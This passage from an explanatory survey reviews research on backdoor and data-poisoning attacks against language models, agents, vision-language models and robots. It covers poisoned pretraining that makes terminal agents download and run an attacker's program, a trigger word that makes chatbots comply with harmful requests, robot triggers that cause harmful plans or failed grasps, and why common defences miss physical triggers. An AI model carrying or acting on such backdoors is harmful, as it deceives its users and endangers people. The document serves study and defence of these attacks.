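The formula predicts that an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. That is only about four more for a hundred times as much data. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit their results equally well, so this one is not reliable outside the range they tested.

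The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the fine-tuning data. When they all came at the start, enough clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. An attacker who contributes data usually can't control its order, but developers often shuffle their training data, which tends to spread the poisoned examples out.

### A file path that activates an agent

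Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned data, and whether it would survive realistic training after pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which they poisoned. The poison was meant to make the agent write a command that would download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

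The researchers then trained the models to act as agents, using only clean data. The models learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally from rewards for completing tasks. Companies train commercial agents in a similar way, but on a far larger scale.

The study compared two triggers. One was a row of ten rare punctuation marks. An attacker would have to put this row somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on Anthropic's own computers, so the attacker would need no access to the agent once it was in use.

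A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Hu and colleagues generated 32 answers to each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the attacker's command. They also reported the share of individual answers that contained it. Both figures are averages of three training runs, measured after all the clean training.

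| Trigger | Model size (weights) | Any of 32 answers | Single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare punctuation | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare punctuation | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare punctuation | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% is the share of prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. It is not the chance that the agent will write the command on a particular run, which was 50.9% on average. If each answer to a prompt had the same independent chance p of containing the command, the chance of at least one success would be

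$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

If p were just 8%, the formula would give about 93%. The actual rate for single answers was much higher, so the formula would predict a success on virtually every prompt. The observed rate was 92.7%, so about 7% of prompts did not produce the command in any of 32 attempts. The backdoor must therefore have worked much better on some prompts than on others.

The rare punctuation is similarly uneven. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success per answer, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once, but only 10.5% did. Most prompts apparently had little or no chance of activating it.

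Hu and colleagues argue that it is appropriate to count an attack as successful if any of 32 answers succeeds, because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker may need only one success. That is reasonable for estimating the risk to a company with many agents, but the single-answer rate is the relevant one for someone who makes a single request. Both rates count commands that the model wrote but the researchers did not let the agents run. In a sample of the commands written in response to file paths, another AI model classified 98.5% as functional.

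### Comparing the two triggers

The file path looks far more effective than the punctuation, but part of the gap may come from differences in the test prompts. Prompts with the path asked the agent to set something up, in some cases with a remote setup script, so downloading and running a program was a natural response. For the punctuation tests, the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. Models trained without poisoned data never wrote the attacker's command in either test.

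The backdoor rarely activated by accident in the tests that measured this. After the clean training, no poisoned model wrote the command in response to 300 ordinary terminal requests. In a separate test with the punctuation removed, at most 0.06% of answers contained the command. The any-of-32 measure put the rate at up to 1.0% of prompts, which shows that repeated sampling makes accidental activations look more common too.

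Paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents triggered the backdoor about as well as those that had. After the first stage of clean training, the success rates for the largest model were 92.0% and 92.2%, so it had not simply memorised the paths. Hu and colleagues report no results for similar setup requests with another company's name in the path, so it is unclear how far the backdoor depended on the word "anthropic".

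### Why 250 documents were not enough

At the full poisoning rate, Hu and colleagues used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, about 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. They also tried 250 documents in five training runs, covering all three model sizes and both triggers. The attack's success rate was 0.0% in every run, even when one successful answer out of 32 was enough to count as a success.

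With the rare punctuation, the largest model wrote the command at least once for 1.4% of prompts when its training data included 2,500 poisoned documents, and for 0.8% when it included 50,000. More poison is unlikely to weaken a backdoor, and the researchers attribute the difference to chance, since they trained only one model at each level. Chance also played a large part in the three runs with the 1.7-billion-weight model and the file path, where success rates by the any-of-32 measure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

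The results of the two studies are compatible. A model that writes gibberish only has to stop producing sensible text, while Hu and colleagues' model had to reproduce a particular command and web address. Souly and colleagues also measured their main result at the end of pretraining, before further training could weaken the backdoor. The figure of 250 documents therefore does not necessarily apply to every kind of backdoor.

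The wording of the poisoned documents mattered as much as their number. Some of Hu and colleagues' documents were sample conversations in which an agent responded to the trigger with the command. Others resembled technical notes and stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. With the file path and the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the documents were notes, but on only 3.2% when they were conversations. The researchers suggest that later training overwrote a habit learned from the conversations but did not correct what the model had learned as a fact. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

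Clean training even made the backdoor easier to activate. Right after pretraining, the backdoor's average success rate in the largest model was 30.2% with the file path as the trigger. It rose to 92.0% after the model was trained on clean examples of how to respond to requests, and later training stages changed it little. A developer who tested the model only right after pretraining could therefore underestimate the backdoor, even with the correct trigger.

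Larger models were more vulnerable in this study, and Hu and colleagues expect the trend to continue. Their largest model was far smaller than commercial models, so the experiment cannot establish how effective the attack would be on them.

### When the model writes the trigger itself

A chatbot's input includes its own earlier answers in the conversation, so an attacker can put the trigger there. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the trigger was the word "dormant". The user first asks a harmless question that is likely to produce the word, perhaps about volcanoes or unused bank accounts. If the model writes "dormant", the backdoor makes it comply with a harmful request in the user's next message. Neither of the user's messages contains the trigger, so a filter that checks only those messages won't detect it.

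The researchers chose "dormant" because it is uncommon but fits several subjects. "Petrichor" is rarer, but a user would have to ask more suspicious-looking questions to get a model to write it without using the word first. To plant the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned four models on 1,000 conversations each. The training data included pairs of conversations with the same harmful request, in which the model complied if its earlier answer contained "dormant" and refused if it did not. The table shows the results with 5% of the conversations poisoned.

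| Model | Wrote "dormant" when prompted | Complied after writing it | Refused when it had not written it | Refused after an unrelated conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 60.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% | 98% |
| Mistral | 50.5% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Gemma | 22.0% | 100% | 82.7% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.5% | 83.8% | 100% | 100% |

The second column gives Zhang and colleagues' attack success rate, which counts only conversations in which the word appeared. Gemma's 100% therefore does not mean that every attempted attack worked. Judging by the percentages, the word appeared in about 25 of 100 Gemma conversations that ended in a harmful request.

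The researchers used questions that did not always produce the word so that they could also test what happened without it. They report that better questions produced it nearly every time, so they treat the second column as the success rate of the whole attack. This is fair for an attacker who has prepared such questions, but not for the conversations in the table.

Gemma's refusal rates suggest that more than the word "dormant" could activate its backdoor. It refused 99% of harmful requests after an unrelated conversation, but only 82.7% after a question meant to produce "dormant", even though the word had not appeared. The model may have learned to respond partly to the subjects of those questions, or to related words in its own answers. LLaMA2 showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and DeepSeek-R1 showed none.

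To see what the word "dormant" changed inside LLaMA2, Zhang and colleagues compared 100 pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the model's first answer contained "dormant" or "serene". An internal signal associated with refusing requests was weaker with "dormant" in 95 of the pairs, although its average fell only from 71.0 to 67.9. Running the same pairs through a model without the backdoor would show how much of that difference came from the poisoned training.

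All the attacks in the study used two rounds, with the harmful request immediately after the answer that contained the trigger. Zhang and colleagues have not established whether the backdoor would still work if several other messages came between them.

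## Triggers in models that combine vision and language

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input, so its trigger can be an object in front of the camera, a phrase in the user's instruction, or both. The glowing hearts in *FIGhost* were a purely visual trigger.

A trigger's possible effects depend on what the model produces. A model that gives driving advice answers in text, so a backdoor can make the advice wrong, or delay it by making it longer. In some robots, a language model writes a plan, such as "find the knife" and then "cut the apple", and other software carries it out. A backdoor can replace a step in that plan. A vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction into movements without writing a plan, and a backdoor can make the robot's gripper close too early or in the wrong place.

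### Words on a poster and words in an instruction

Suppose someone has poisoned a delivery robot's model so that the words "harvest fair" make the robot drive to the wrong address. The words are a physical trigger if the camera records them on a poster, and a phrase trigger if a customer types them into the delivery instructions. Without the backdoor, the words would not affect where the robot drives in either case.

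A poster with the words "Robots must leave all parcels here" could also cause a wrong delivery, but this attack needs no backdoor. The model reads the poster and follows it as if the customer had given the order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because models do not reliably separate their user's instructions from other text they encounter. *STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) similarly distinguishes backdoors, which depend on an association planted beforehand, from attacks that only manipulate the input of a model in use.

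| | Backdoor, words on a poster | Backdoor, words in the instruction | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Harvest fair" | "Harvest fair" | "Robots must leave all parcels here" |
| Effect on an honest model | None | None | Wrong delivery |
| Effect of rewording the text | Usually stops the attack | Usually stops the attack | Attack usually still works |
| Does a clean copy of the model help? | Yes | Yes | No |

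Rewording the text is a less conclusive test than running a clean model on the same input, because a semantic trigger can also survive rewording.

### Reflections that delay an answer

In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used faint reflections as triggers, like those of a passing car in a windscreen. They poisoned 10% of the training images in DriveLM, a collection of driving scenes with questions and answers, by laying a pale picture of a person, bicycle, car, motorbike, bus or bird over the front camera's view. For these images, they also put a long, irrelevant passage before the correct answer, either a funny story or a notice that the model needed an update. The harm would come from the delay in giving the correct answer.

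An attack succeeded if the model produced the passage. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six reflected objects.

| Model | Funny story | Update notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (2 billion weights) | 0–21.5% | 12.3–45.8% |
| LLaMA-Adapter (7 billion weights) | 13.4–28.1% | 21.7–42.9% |

A model without the backdoor would hardly ever begin an answer about traffic with an update notice, so almost all of these successes must come from the backdoor. Even the best combination failed more than half the time. The success rate also depended heavily on the passage. On Qwen2-VL, a reflected car produced the notice 45.8% of the time but the story only 4.5%.

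Liu and colleagues measured the delay by the length of the answer in words. With a reflected motorbike and the funny story, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 176.7 to 228.8 words, but the story appeared in only 28% of those answers. If the story accounts for all the extra words, it made each affected answer about 186 words longer and did not delay the others. A car could not wait for even an ordinary 177-word answer before braking in an emergency, so the attack matters more for slower decisions, such as choosing a route. The reflections were digital and the tests used stored images, so the study does not show whether a real reflection would work.

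### Graffiti combined with a change of language

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor meant to activate only when a building has graffiti on it and the question is in Chinese instead of English. The change of language is a semantic trigger because any Chinese question will work. The researchers used an image generator to add graffiti to walls in DriveLM scenes and translated the questions. They poisoned two sizes of the driving model DriveVLM so that its answers would include text chosen by the attacker.

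The paper's abstract reports a 90% attack success rate and no false positives at a poisoning rate of 10%. The detailed results are different.

| Poisoning rate | Success, smaller model | Success, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 75% | 75% |
| 5% | 85% | 95% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 86.7% | 90% |

The 90% is the larger model's average over three poisoning rates. The attack always worked when 10% of the data was poisoned, and it worked three times out of four at 2.5%. The larger model had no false positives at any of the three rates, while the smaller one had a false positive rate of 0.56% with 10% of the data poisoned.

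These tests were small. All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests as few as 20 triggered inputs, and the false positive rates are consistent with 180 to 195 clean inputs per model. A model with no false positives in 190 attempts could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 1.6%. As in the reflection study, the graffiti was digital and no vehicle was involved.

Wang and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two triggers. These are the average success rates.

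| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 30% | 11.7% |
| Chinese only | 85% | 95% |
| Both | 86.7% | 90% |

Graffiti added almost nothing to the success rate, and the larger model did better without it. The researchers argue that it is meant to prevent accidental activations. For the smaller model, they report an average false positive rate of 0.19% with both triggers and 0.36% with Chinese alone, apparently a difference between one false positive and two.

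It is also doubtful that the backdoor needs both graffiti and a Chinese question. The two always appeared together in the poisoned examples, while the clean questions were in English. A model that reacts to any Chinese question would fit this training data perfectly, and the results for Chinese alone show how easily the model learns that rule. English questions can't reveal the problem, so a tester would have to ask Chinese questions about scenes without graffiti. Wang and colleagues report no such test of the combined backdoor.

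### How much a second condition reduces accidents

A backdoor that truly requires two conditions should activate by accident much less often than one that requires either alone. Let G mean that graffiti is in view and C that the question is in Chinese. The chance that both happen is

$$P(G\cap C)=P(C)\,P(G\mid C)$$

where P(G | C) is the chance of graffiti in view when the question is in Chinese. Suppose that, among a million ordinary questions, one in 50 comes with graffiti in view and one in 200 is in Chinese. If the two are independent, P(G | C) is still one in 50, and both occur together in one question out of 10,000, or 100 times in a million.

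The two conditions may well not be independent. Perhaps people who ask in Chinese often drive in city districts, where graffiti is in view for one in five of their questions. The combination then occurs 1,000 times, ten times as often as it would under independence, although neither condition has become more common. The correlation between the two is only about 0.09. When both conditions are rare, a correlation too weak to notice can largely determine how often they occur together. Dependence can also make the combination rarer, and two conditions that never coincide would never trigger the backdoor by accident. The combination can never occur more often than the rarer condition, which here occurs 5,000 times.

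All this assumes that the model has learned to wait for both. If it responds to the full trigger at rate a, to Chinese alone at rate q_C and to graffiti alone at rate q_G, the chance of an accidental activation is

$$P(G\cap C)\,a+P(C\text{ only})\,q_C+P(G\text{ only})\,q_G$$

The next table assumes that the full trigger always works. In the last row, Chinese alone works 90% of the time and graffiti alone never does.

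| Backdoor | Accidental activations per million questions |
|---|---|
| Needs only graffiti | 20,000 |
| Needs only Chinese | 5,000 |
| Needs both, independent | 100 |
| Needs both, graffiti in view for a fifth of Chinese questions | 1,000 |
| Meant to need both, but usually reacts to Chinese alone | 4,510 |

In the last case, the second condition does little to prevent accidental activation. An attacker can try to avoid this by adding training examples in which only one condition is present and the model behaves normally, as earlier researchers did with incomplete sets of trigger words.

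Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, planted backdoors in a small vision-language-action model. One backdoor required both a particular starting posture of the robot arm and a faint digital pattern in the camera image. The poisoned data included frames with only one of these conditions, paired with the correct movement. The researchers tested the model on 100 stored frames from each of two tasks. On a cube-sorting task, the full trigger activated the backdoor 79% of the time, and a partial trigger never did. On a pick-and-place task, the full trigger activated it 43% of the time and a partial trigger 46%. The same training method therefore made the backdoor depend on both conditions in the first task but not in the second.

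Two other versions added a tag with the word "disrupt" to the instruction. These versions succeeded 63–71% of the time, but never with a "restore" tag, which kept the arm working normally even when the physical conditions were present. The study also shows a real robot arm drifting away from an object, but the researchers scripted that movement as an illustration, so it doesn't test a poisoned model.

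Another design requires the two conditions to be met in order. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, describes a method in which a trigger word makes a language model write malicious code for a robot, and an object in view later activates that code. However, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) note in *MuTRAP* that the attacker plants this behaviour through examples in the prompt, not in the model's weights. It is therefore not a backdoor in the sense used here, and filtering or changing the prompt can remove it.

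### Objects that make a robot miss

TrojanRobot is an attack on a physical robot that handles objects. According to *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, the attacker inserts an extra vision-language model between the part of the system that plans the task and the part that finds objects. When the extra model detects the trigger object, it changes the written instructions it passes on. The original models can stay unchanged, so testing them separately would not reveal the attack. But the attacker must be able to add a component to the robot's software, which requires much more access than contributing training data.

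*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts the backdoor in the model that controls the robot's movements. Some of its triggers depend on an object's state, such as an upside-down cup, and others on something in the background, such as a potted plant. The attacker in this study controls the model's final training and then publishes the model. One version of the attack adds a small error at the start of a movement, and the error grows until the gripper misses its target.

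In simulation, this version had success rates of 64.4% to 100% with object states and 66.7% to 100% with background objects, depending on the group of tasks. Most of these percentages are consistent with about 45 triggered trials per group. The backdoor could also respond to an object's state rather than just its presence. On one group of tasks, an upside-down cup caused failure at least 95% of the time, compared with about 10% for a cup standing upright or on its side.

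An and colleagues count any failed task as a successful attack, even if the robot would have failed anyway. In the group with the 64.4% rate, the backdoored model failed 17.2% of tasks without the trigger, so the true effect could be closer to 47 percentage points. But the figures are hard to correct because one control model failed 15.6% of the same tasks without the trigger, yet its reported attack success rate was 0%. By the paper's definition, that rate should have been much higher, so the researchers may have excluded some ordinary failures.

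They also trained a real Franka robot arm on ten desktop and kitchen tasks, with ten demonstrations of each. In one case, the trigger was a white bag in the background, which made the arm stop short of an ink bottle and close its gripper on nothing. In another, a cup with its lid on made the arm miss a bowl. The paper describes the real arm's failures as consistent but doesn't report the number of trials or a success rate, so these cases are much weaker evidence than the simulations.

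Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State Backdoor* that visible objects are unreliable triggers because their appearance varies too much. They instead use the robot arm's starting posture, which a maintenance technician could set. *STEPTRIGGER* uses the pattern of pressure on a simulated four-legged robot's feet as it walks over small stones. Both triggers are signals from the robot's own joints or feet rather than objects or phrases, so removing suspicious objects from the scene or checking the user's words would not necessarily stop such attacks.

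### Phrases that choose how a grasp fails

An and colleagues rejected phrase triggers partly because changes in wording had little effect on their clean model. When they added "with cup" to an instruction to open a drawer, the robot still opened the drawer. When they removed the word "bowl" from "put the bowl on the plate", it still moved the bowl. But they ran these tests only on a clean model, and poisoning can teach a model to respond to a phrase it would otherwise ignore.

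In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that this works on π0.5, a newer model from the same family. They planted four backdoors in one model, each triggered by its own ordinary phrase at the start of the instruction and each making the robot fail in a different way. They counted an attack as successful only if the gripper first opened or closed within a small distance of the point the attacker had chosen, a much stricter measure than counting every failed task.

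The researchers tested the model on a real robot arm that had to pick up a toy eggplant or a cup and put it down elsewhere. They ran 30 trials of each task under each condition.

| Phrase before the instruction | Planted failure | Eggplant | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| "From the robot's perspective" | Gripper closes too early | 100% | 100% |
| "Based on the task description" | Gripper closes in the wrong place | 100% | 100% |
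| "Based on how the objects are arranged" | Gripper opens too early | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| "With the desired result in mind" | Gripper releases in the wrong place | 96.6% | 96.6% |

The attack failed in about 5 of 240 triggered trials. Without a trigger, the backdoored model completed the eggplant task in 28 of 30 trials and the cup task in all 30, compared with 29 and 30 for a model without the backdoor. This is the strongest hardware evidence among the robot studies described here, but it covers only two tasks on one robot arm. A model with a true success rate of about 90% could still succeed in all 30 trials.

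These failures look like ordinary mistakes. Someone who sees a robot drop a cup just short of a table would probably blame the robot rather than the wording of the instruction. The trigger phrases are also ordinary, so users could set off the backdoor by accident.

A failure this specific can be hard to plant. The trigger phrase is present for the whole task, but the movements differ from normal for only a short time, 23 actions in one example. A model that ignores the phrase therefore has a low loss on nearly every training step. In one group of simulated tasks, ordinary poisoning of another model, OpenVLA-OFT, never made the gripper open early at the chosen point. Liu and colleagues added a term to the loss that compares the model's movements with and without the phrase, which raised the attack's success rate to 99.4%. But on π0.5, ordinary poisoning achieved 100% in the equivalent test.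 An attacker who can only supply training data might therefore still succeed on some models.

### Trigger words in a robot's plan

*MuTRAP*, from Binghamton University, attacks a language model that writes plans for a household robot. The planner reads only text, while a separate camera system locates the objects. Many robots share one large language model on a server, and each robot adds a small set of trained values to adapt it to its own tasks. The attacker poisons only those values, so inspecting the large model would not reveal the backdoor.

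The planner wrote the attacker's harmful steps 97.3% to 100% of the time across seven language models when the instruction contained a meaningless trigger word such as "herical". Without the trigger, at least 99.4% of the plans were safe. Al Nahian and colleagues also used a simulator to run plans made without the trigger for six household tasks, with 65 to 128 samples per task. Average success was slightly higher after the attack for all five models tested, but success on individual tasks changed a lot. One model's success at using a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%.

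An attacker may want several trigger words so that no single word keeps appearing before accidents. When the researchers planted ten words chosen by hand, other words in the same position activated the backdoor up to 71.6% of the time, apparently because the model had learned to react to almost any extra word there. Choosing the words by optimisation reduced the rate to 2.5%. These figures don't measure how often accidents would happen in normal use, because people rarely add a stray word to an instruction.

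In a hardware demonstration with no reported success rate, a robot arm on a wheeled base received the instruction "serve apple herical" and moved a toy knife to cut a toy hand. *AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words* (gHale, 2026) describes a version with the trigger "CF", a rare token also used in early attacks on language models. In that trade report, the researcher Adnan Siraj Rakin points out that many robotics companies may use models trained by third parties, which makes such an attack practical.

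An attacker who can give a robot instructions could directly tell it to do something harmful, so a backdoor is useful mainly because it makes the request look harmless to bystanders and to software that checks the user's words. A defender can check the robot's plan instead.

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, develops such a check. A second language model, which the defender must be able to trust, examines each step in turn and keeps track of what has changed in the room. Throwing away a cardboard box is harmless, for example, unless the robot put someone's medicine in it a few steps earlier. The researchers tested the check by inserting harmful actions into copies of 750 harmless household plans, sometimes spreading the actions across many ordinary steps.

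The next table compares reading the whole plan at once with checking it step by step. Precision is the share of flagged plans that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the check flags.

| Model used as judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, step by step | Recall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
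| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, the step-by-step check mostly added false alarms. They flagged harmless steps such as walking towards a bin or switching on a second light. Nearly a third of the plans that Grok-3-mini flagged were harmless. Three other models found only 50.7% to 78.7% of the harmful plans when they read whole plans at once, and checking each step raised their recall substantially.

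In a real home, harmful plans would be far rarer than in the test, so a larger share of alarms would be false. Altaweel and colleagues also inserted the harmful steps themselves rather than taking plans from a planner with the *MuTRAP* backdoor. A plan to cut someone's hand should be among the easier to catch. The failures in *TrapVLA* would be much harder to catch, because that model produces movements without a written plan, and "pick up the cup" remains a harmless instruction even if the gripper closes too early.

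## Why physical triggers are hard to filter

Defenders can recognise a harmful robot plan in a model's output, but a wrong name from a face-recognition system looks like any other name. They therefore try to stop the attack before the model produces an output, by removing poisoned photos before training, inspecting the trained model, or rejecting incoming photos that contain triggers.

The argument that physical triggers defeat such filters relies on four claims. A poisoned photo looks ordinary because it shows a real object. The same object appears in harmless photos, so a developer can't simply delete every photo that contains it. The model processes photos with the trigger much as it processes clean ones, so software has little to detect. The labels may also be correct, in which case checking them doesn't help.

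### Four ways to look for a backdoor

Wenger and colleagues tested four defences from 2018 and 2019 on their face-recognition models. Earlier evaluations had used only digital triggers.

| Defence | What it examines | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The finished model | A small patch can turn any image into the target class |
| Activation Clustering | Training images | Images with the trigger activate different neurons |
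| Spectral Signatures | Training images | Poisoned images are outliers among images with the same label |
| STRIP | Images the model receives in use | The trigger still works when another image is blended with it |

Neural Cleanse takes a set of clean images and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give them all a particular label y:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x}\ell\big(\theta,\,(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta,\;y\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

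The mask m determines which pixels to replace, Δ is the pattern that replaces them, and λ sets the penalty on patch size. It normally takes a large patch to make a clean model classify every face as the same person. If the model has a sticker backdoor, a patch the size of the sticker may be enough to make it output the target label.

The software repeats the search for every label and compares the patch sizes. A label's score is the distance between its patch size and the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. A patch smaller than the median with a score above 2 suggests a backdoor. If the median patch covers 4,000 pixels and the median distance is 400, a 600-pixel patch would score 5.7. A 3,200-pixel patch, perhaps for a pair of sunglasses, would score only 1.3 and would not be flagged.

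Activation Clustering records how strongly the neurons in a late layer respond to each training image. It then uses these responses to split the images with each label into two clusters. If someone has labelled stickered stop signs "speed limit", one "speed limit" cluster should contain the real speed limit signs and the other the stop signs. The smaller cluster is normally the suspicious one.

Spectral Signatures uses similar measurements but looks for outliers. For all the images with one label, it finds the direction v in which their neuron activity varies most. An image with activity h then gets the score

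$$s=\big(v\cdot(h-\bar h)\big)^2$$

where h̄ is the average for that label. The developer removes the images with the highest scores and trains the model again.

STRIP checks each photo the model receives during use. It blends the photo separately with many randomly chosen clean images and records the model's predictions. These should vary across blends for an ordinary photo but stay on the target label if a trigger dominates. STRIP measures this variation by entropy, which is low when the model keeps making the same confident prediction, and flags photos with low entropy.

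### Results with real objects

The table shows results for the six objects that worked well as triggers, with a quarter of the training photos poisoned. The Neural Cleanse figures are the share of backdoored models it flagged, and the figures for the other three defences are the share of poisoned or triggered photos they found.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | STRIP |
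|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 43% | 44% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 47% | 41% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 54% | 43% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 48% | 44% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 42% | 45% | 39% |

There was one model for each of the ten target people, so the 60% detection rate for dot stickers probably means that Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in six of ten models. It missed every bandana backdoor and every tattoo backdoor. The bandana's large size could explain the first result, but the tattoos were small. Wenger and colleagues do not explain why it detected dot backdoors so much more often.

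Activation Clustering wrongly flagged 58–74% of clean photos and caught at most 54% of poisoned ones, so discarding photos at random would have worked at least as well.

Spectral Signatures found over 40% of the poisoned photos, but removing them and retraining lowered the attack's success rate by less than 2%. The small drop is unsurprising given how many poisoned photos remained. The training set had about 428 clean photos and 143 poisoned ones, so removing 43% of the poisoned photos leaves about 81. Even if the filter removes no clean photos, those 81 still make up 16% of the training set, within the 15–25% that the attack needs.

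Wenger and colleagues set STRIP to wrongly flag 5% of clean photos. It flagged photos with the trigger sunglasses about eight times as often, which is useful but not enough for a reliable filter. At an entrance with 1,000 honest visitors a day, guards would face about 50 false alarms daily, and someone wearing the sunglasses would still get past the filter more than half the time. They think real objects become hard to see when STRIP blends a photo with other images, whereas digital triggers often have bright, distinctive patterns that remain visible.

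### How similar the model's responses are

To explain why Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures failed, Wenger and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between neuron activity for clean photos and for photos with the trigger. This correlation is 1 when two sets of values rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

| Trigger | Last convolutional layer | Last fully connected layer |
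|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Sunglasses | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Tattoo, outline | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| White tape | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Bandana | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The convolutional layer detects visual features, and the fully connected layer, near the output, combines them. The researchers suggest the correlations are high because the model already represents real objects much as it represents other features of clean photos.

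This evidence has two weaknesses. The paper gives no correlations for digital triggers, so it doesn't show that these values are unusually high. It also doesn't make clear which models the values come from. The main text refers to backdoored models in general, but the table's caption mentions only a model with a sunglasses backdoor. If the caption is right, the sunglasses were the only active trigger, and they had the lowest correlations, 0.60 and 0.33.

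The high poisoning rate may also explain part of the failure. All the poisoned photos had the same label, so the target person's folder contained about 143 poisoned photos and only 43 clean ones. A method that flags a small cluster or a few outliers could easily flag the clean photos instead. Testing digital triggers at the same poisoning rate would show how much of the failure came from using physical objects.

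### Objects that are already in the photos

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* creates backdoors by relabeling existing photos. To find suitable objects in two public collections, ImageNet and Open Images, Wenger and colleagues built a network linking kinds of objects that appeared together in enough images. The best-connected objects were candidate triggers.

In Open Images, jeans appeared with motorcycles, umbrellas and horses. Chairs and wheels were also good candidate triggers. In ImageNet, doormats appeared with beagles, golden retrievers and guinea pigs. The researchers excluded human body parts, such as hands and eyes, because they would activate the backdoor by accident too often.

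They tested the same four defences on backdoors with six of these objects. Neural Cleanse identified the target label in 16% of models. Activation Clustering found 9.7% of the poisoned images, and STRIP found 4%. Spectral Signatures found 65%, but retraining without those images reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average.

These results support the idea that ordinary objects are hard to filter out. A developer who deleted every picture with jeans or a chair would lose a lot of good data. But common objects also cause problems for the attacker, because if correctly labelled photos of people in jeans remain in the training set, the model learns from them that jeans don't change the answer. Wenger and colleagues avoided this conflict by choosing clean images without the trigger object, which an attacker who controls only part of a dataset can't do.

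The attack also noticeably lowered clean accuracy, from 79% to 72%. Defenders could use the same network of objects to check, for each well-connected object, whether an implausible share of its pictures have the same label. The paper itself suggests using the method to find misleading associations in datasets.

### What a label check would find

The relabelled pictures still have wrong labels, and so do the poisoned photos in the face-recognition study. Each photo looks ordinary on its own, but roughly seven in ten photos in the target person's folder showed someone else, usually wearing the same accessory. Anyone who opened the folder would notice.

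Even a low poisoning rate can be easy to notice if all the poisoned images share one label. ImageNet has about 1,300 images in each of its 1,000 classes. Poisoning 0.5% of the dataset would put about 6,500 mislabeled images in the target class, five times the number of correct ones. An auditor who checked ten images per class, at five seconds each, would need about 14 hours and would almost certainly find the problem.

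This is a strong objection to the idea that physical poisoning is invisible, but it is weaker when the attacker needs only a few images or spreads them over several target classes. It doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model without its training data, and it fails if the attacker can poison photos without changing their labels.

### Correct labels and no visible object

The simplest way to keep the labels correct is to add photos of the target person wearing the trigger. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) found that this usually fails. They tested sunglasses as the trigger on five pairs of volunteers, each made up of an attacker and a target. With 10% of the target's photos poisoned, the attack never worked for four pairs. It worked 81.5% of the time for the fifth, probably because the target sometimes wore similar glasses.

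A more effective method keeps the trigger out of the training set. Suppose an employee wants a face-recognition system to mistake him for the chief executive when he wears a particular pair of sunglasses. The attacker slightly alters the pixels of correctly labelled photos of the executive, in which nobody wears the sunglasses, choosing the changes so that training on these photos has nearly the same effect on the model as training on photos of the employee in the sunglasses labelled with the executive's name.

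With this method, real sunglasses activated the backdoor 97.8–100% of the time across the five pairs. The attack was much weaker on animal photos, where a tennis ball trigger made the model mistake a cat for the target animal only 10.3–36.3% of the time. Dao and colleagues suggest the difference arises because sunglasses hide important parts of a face, while a tennis ball leaves the cat's features visible.

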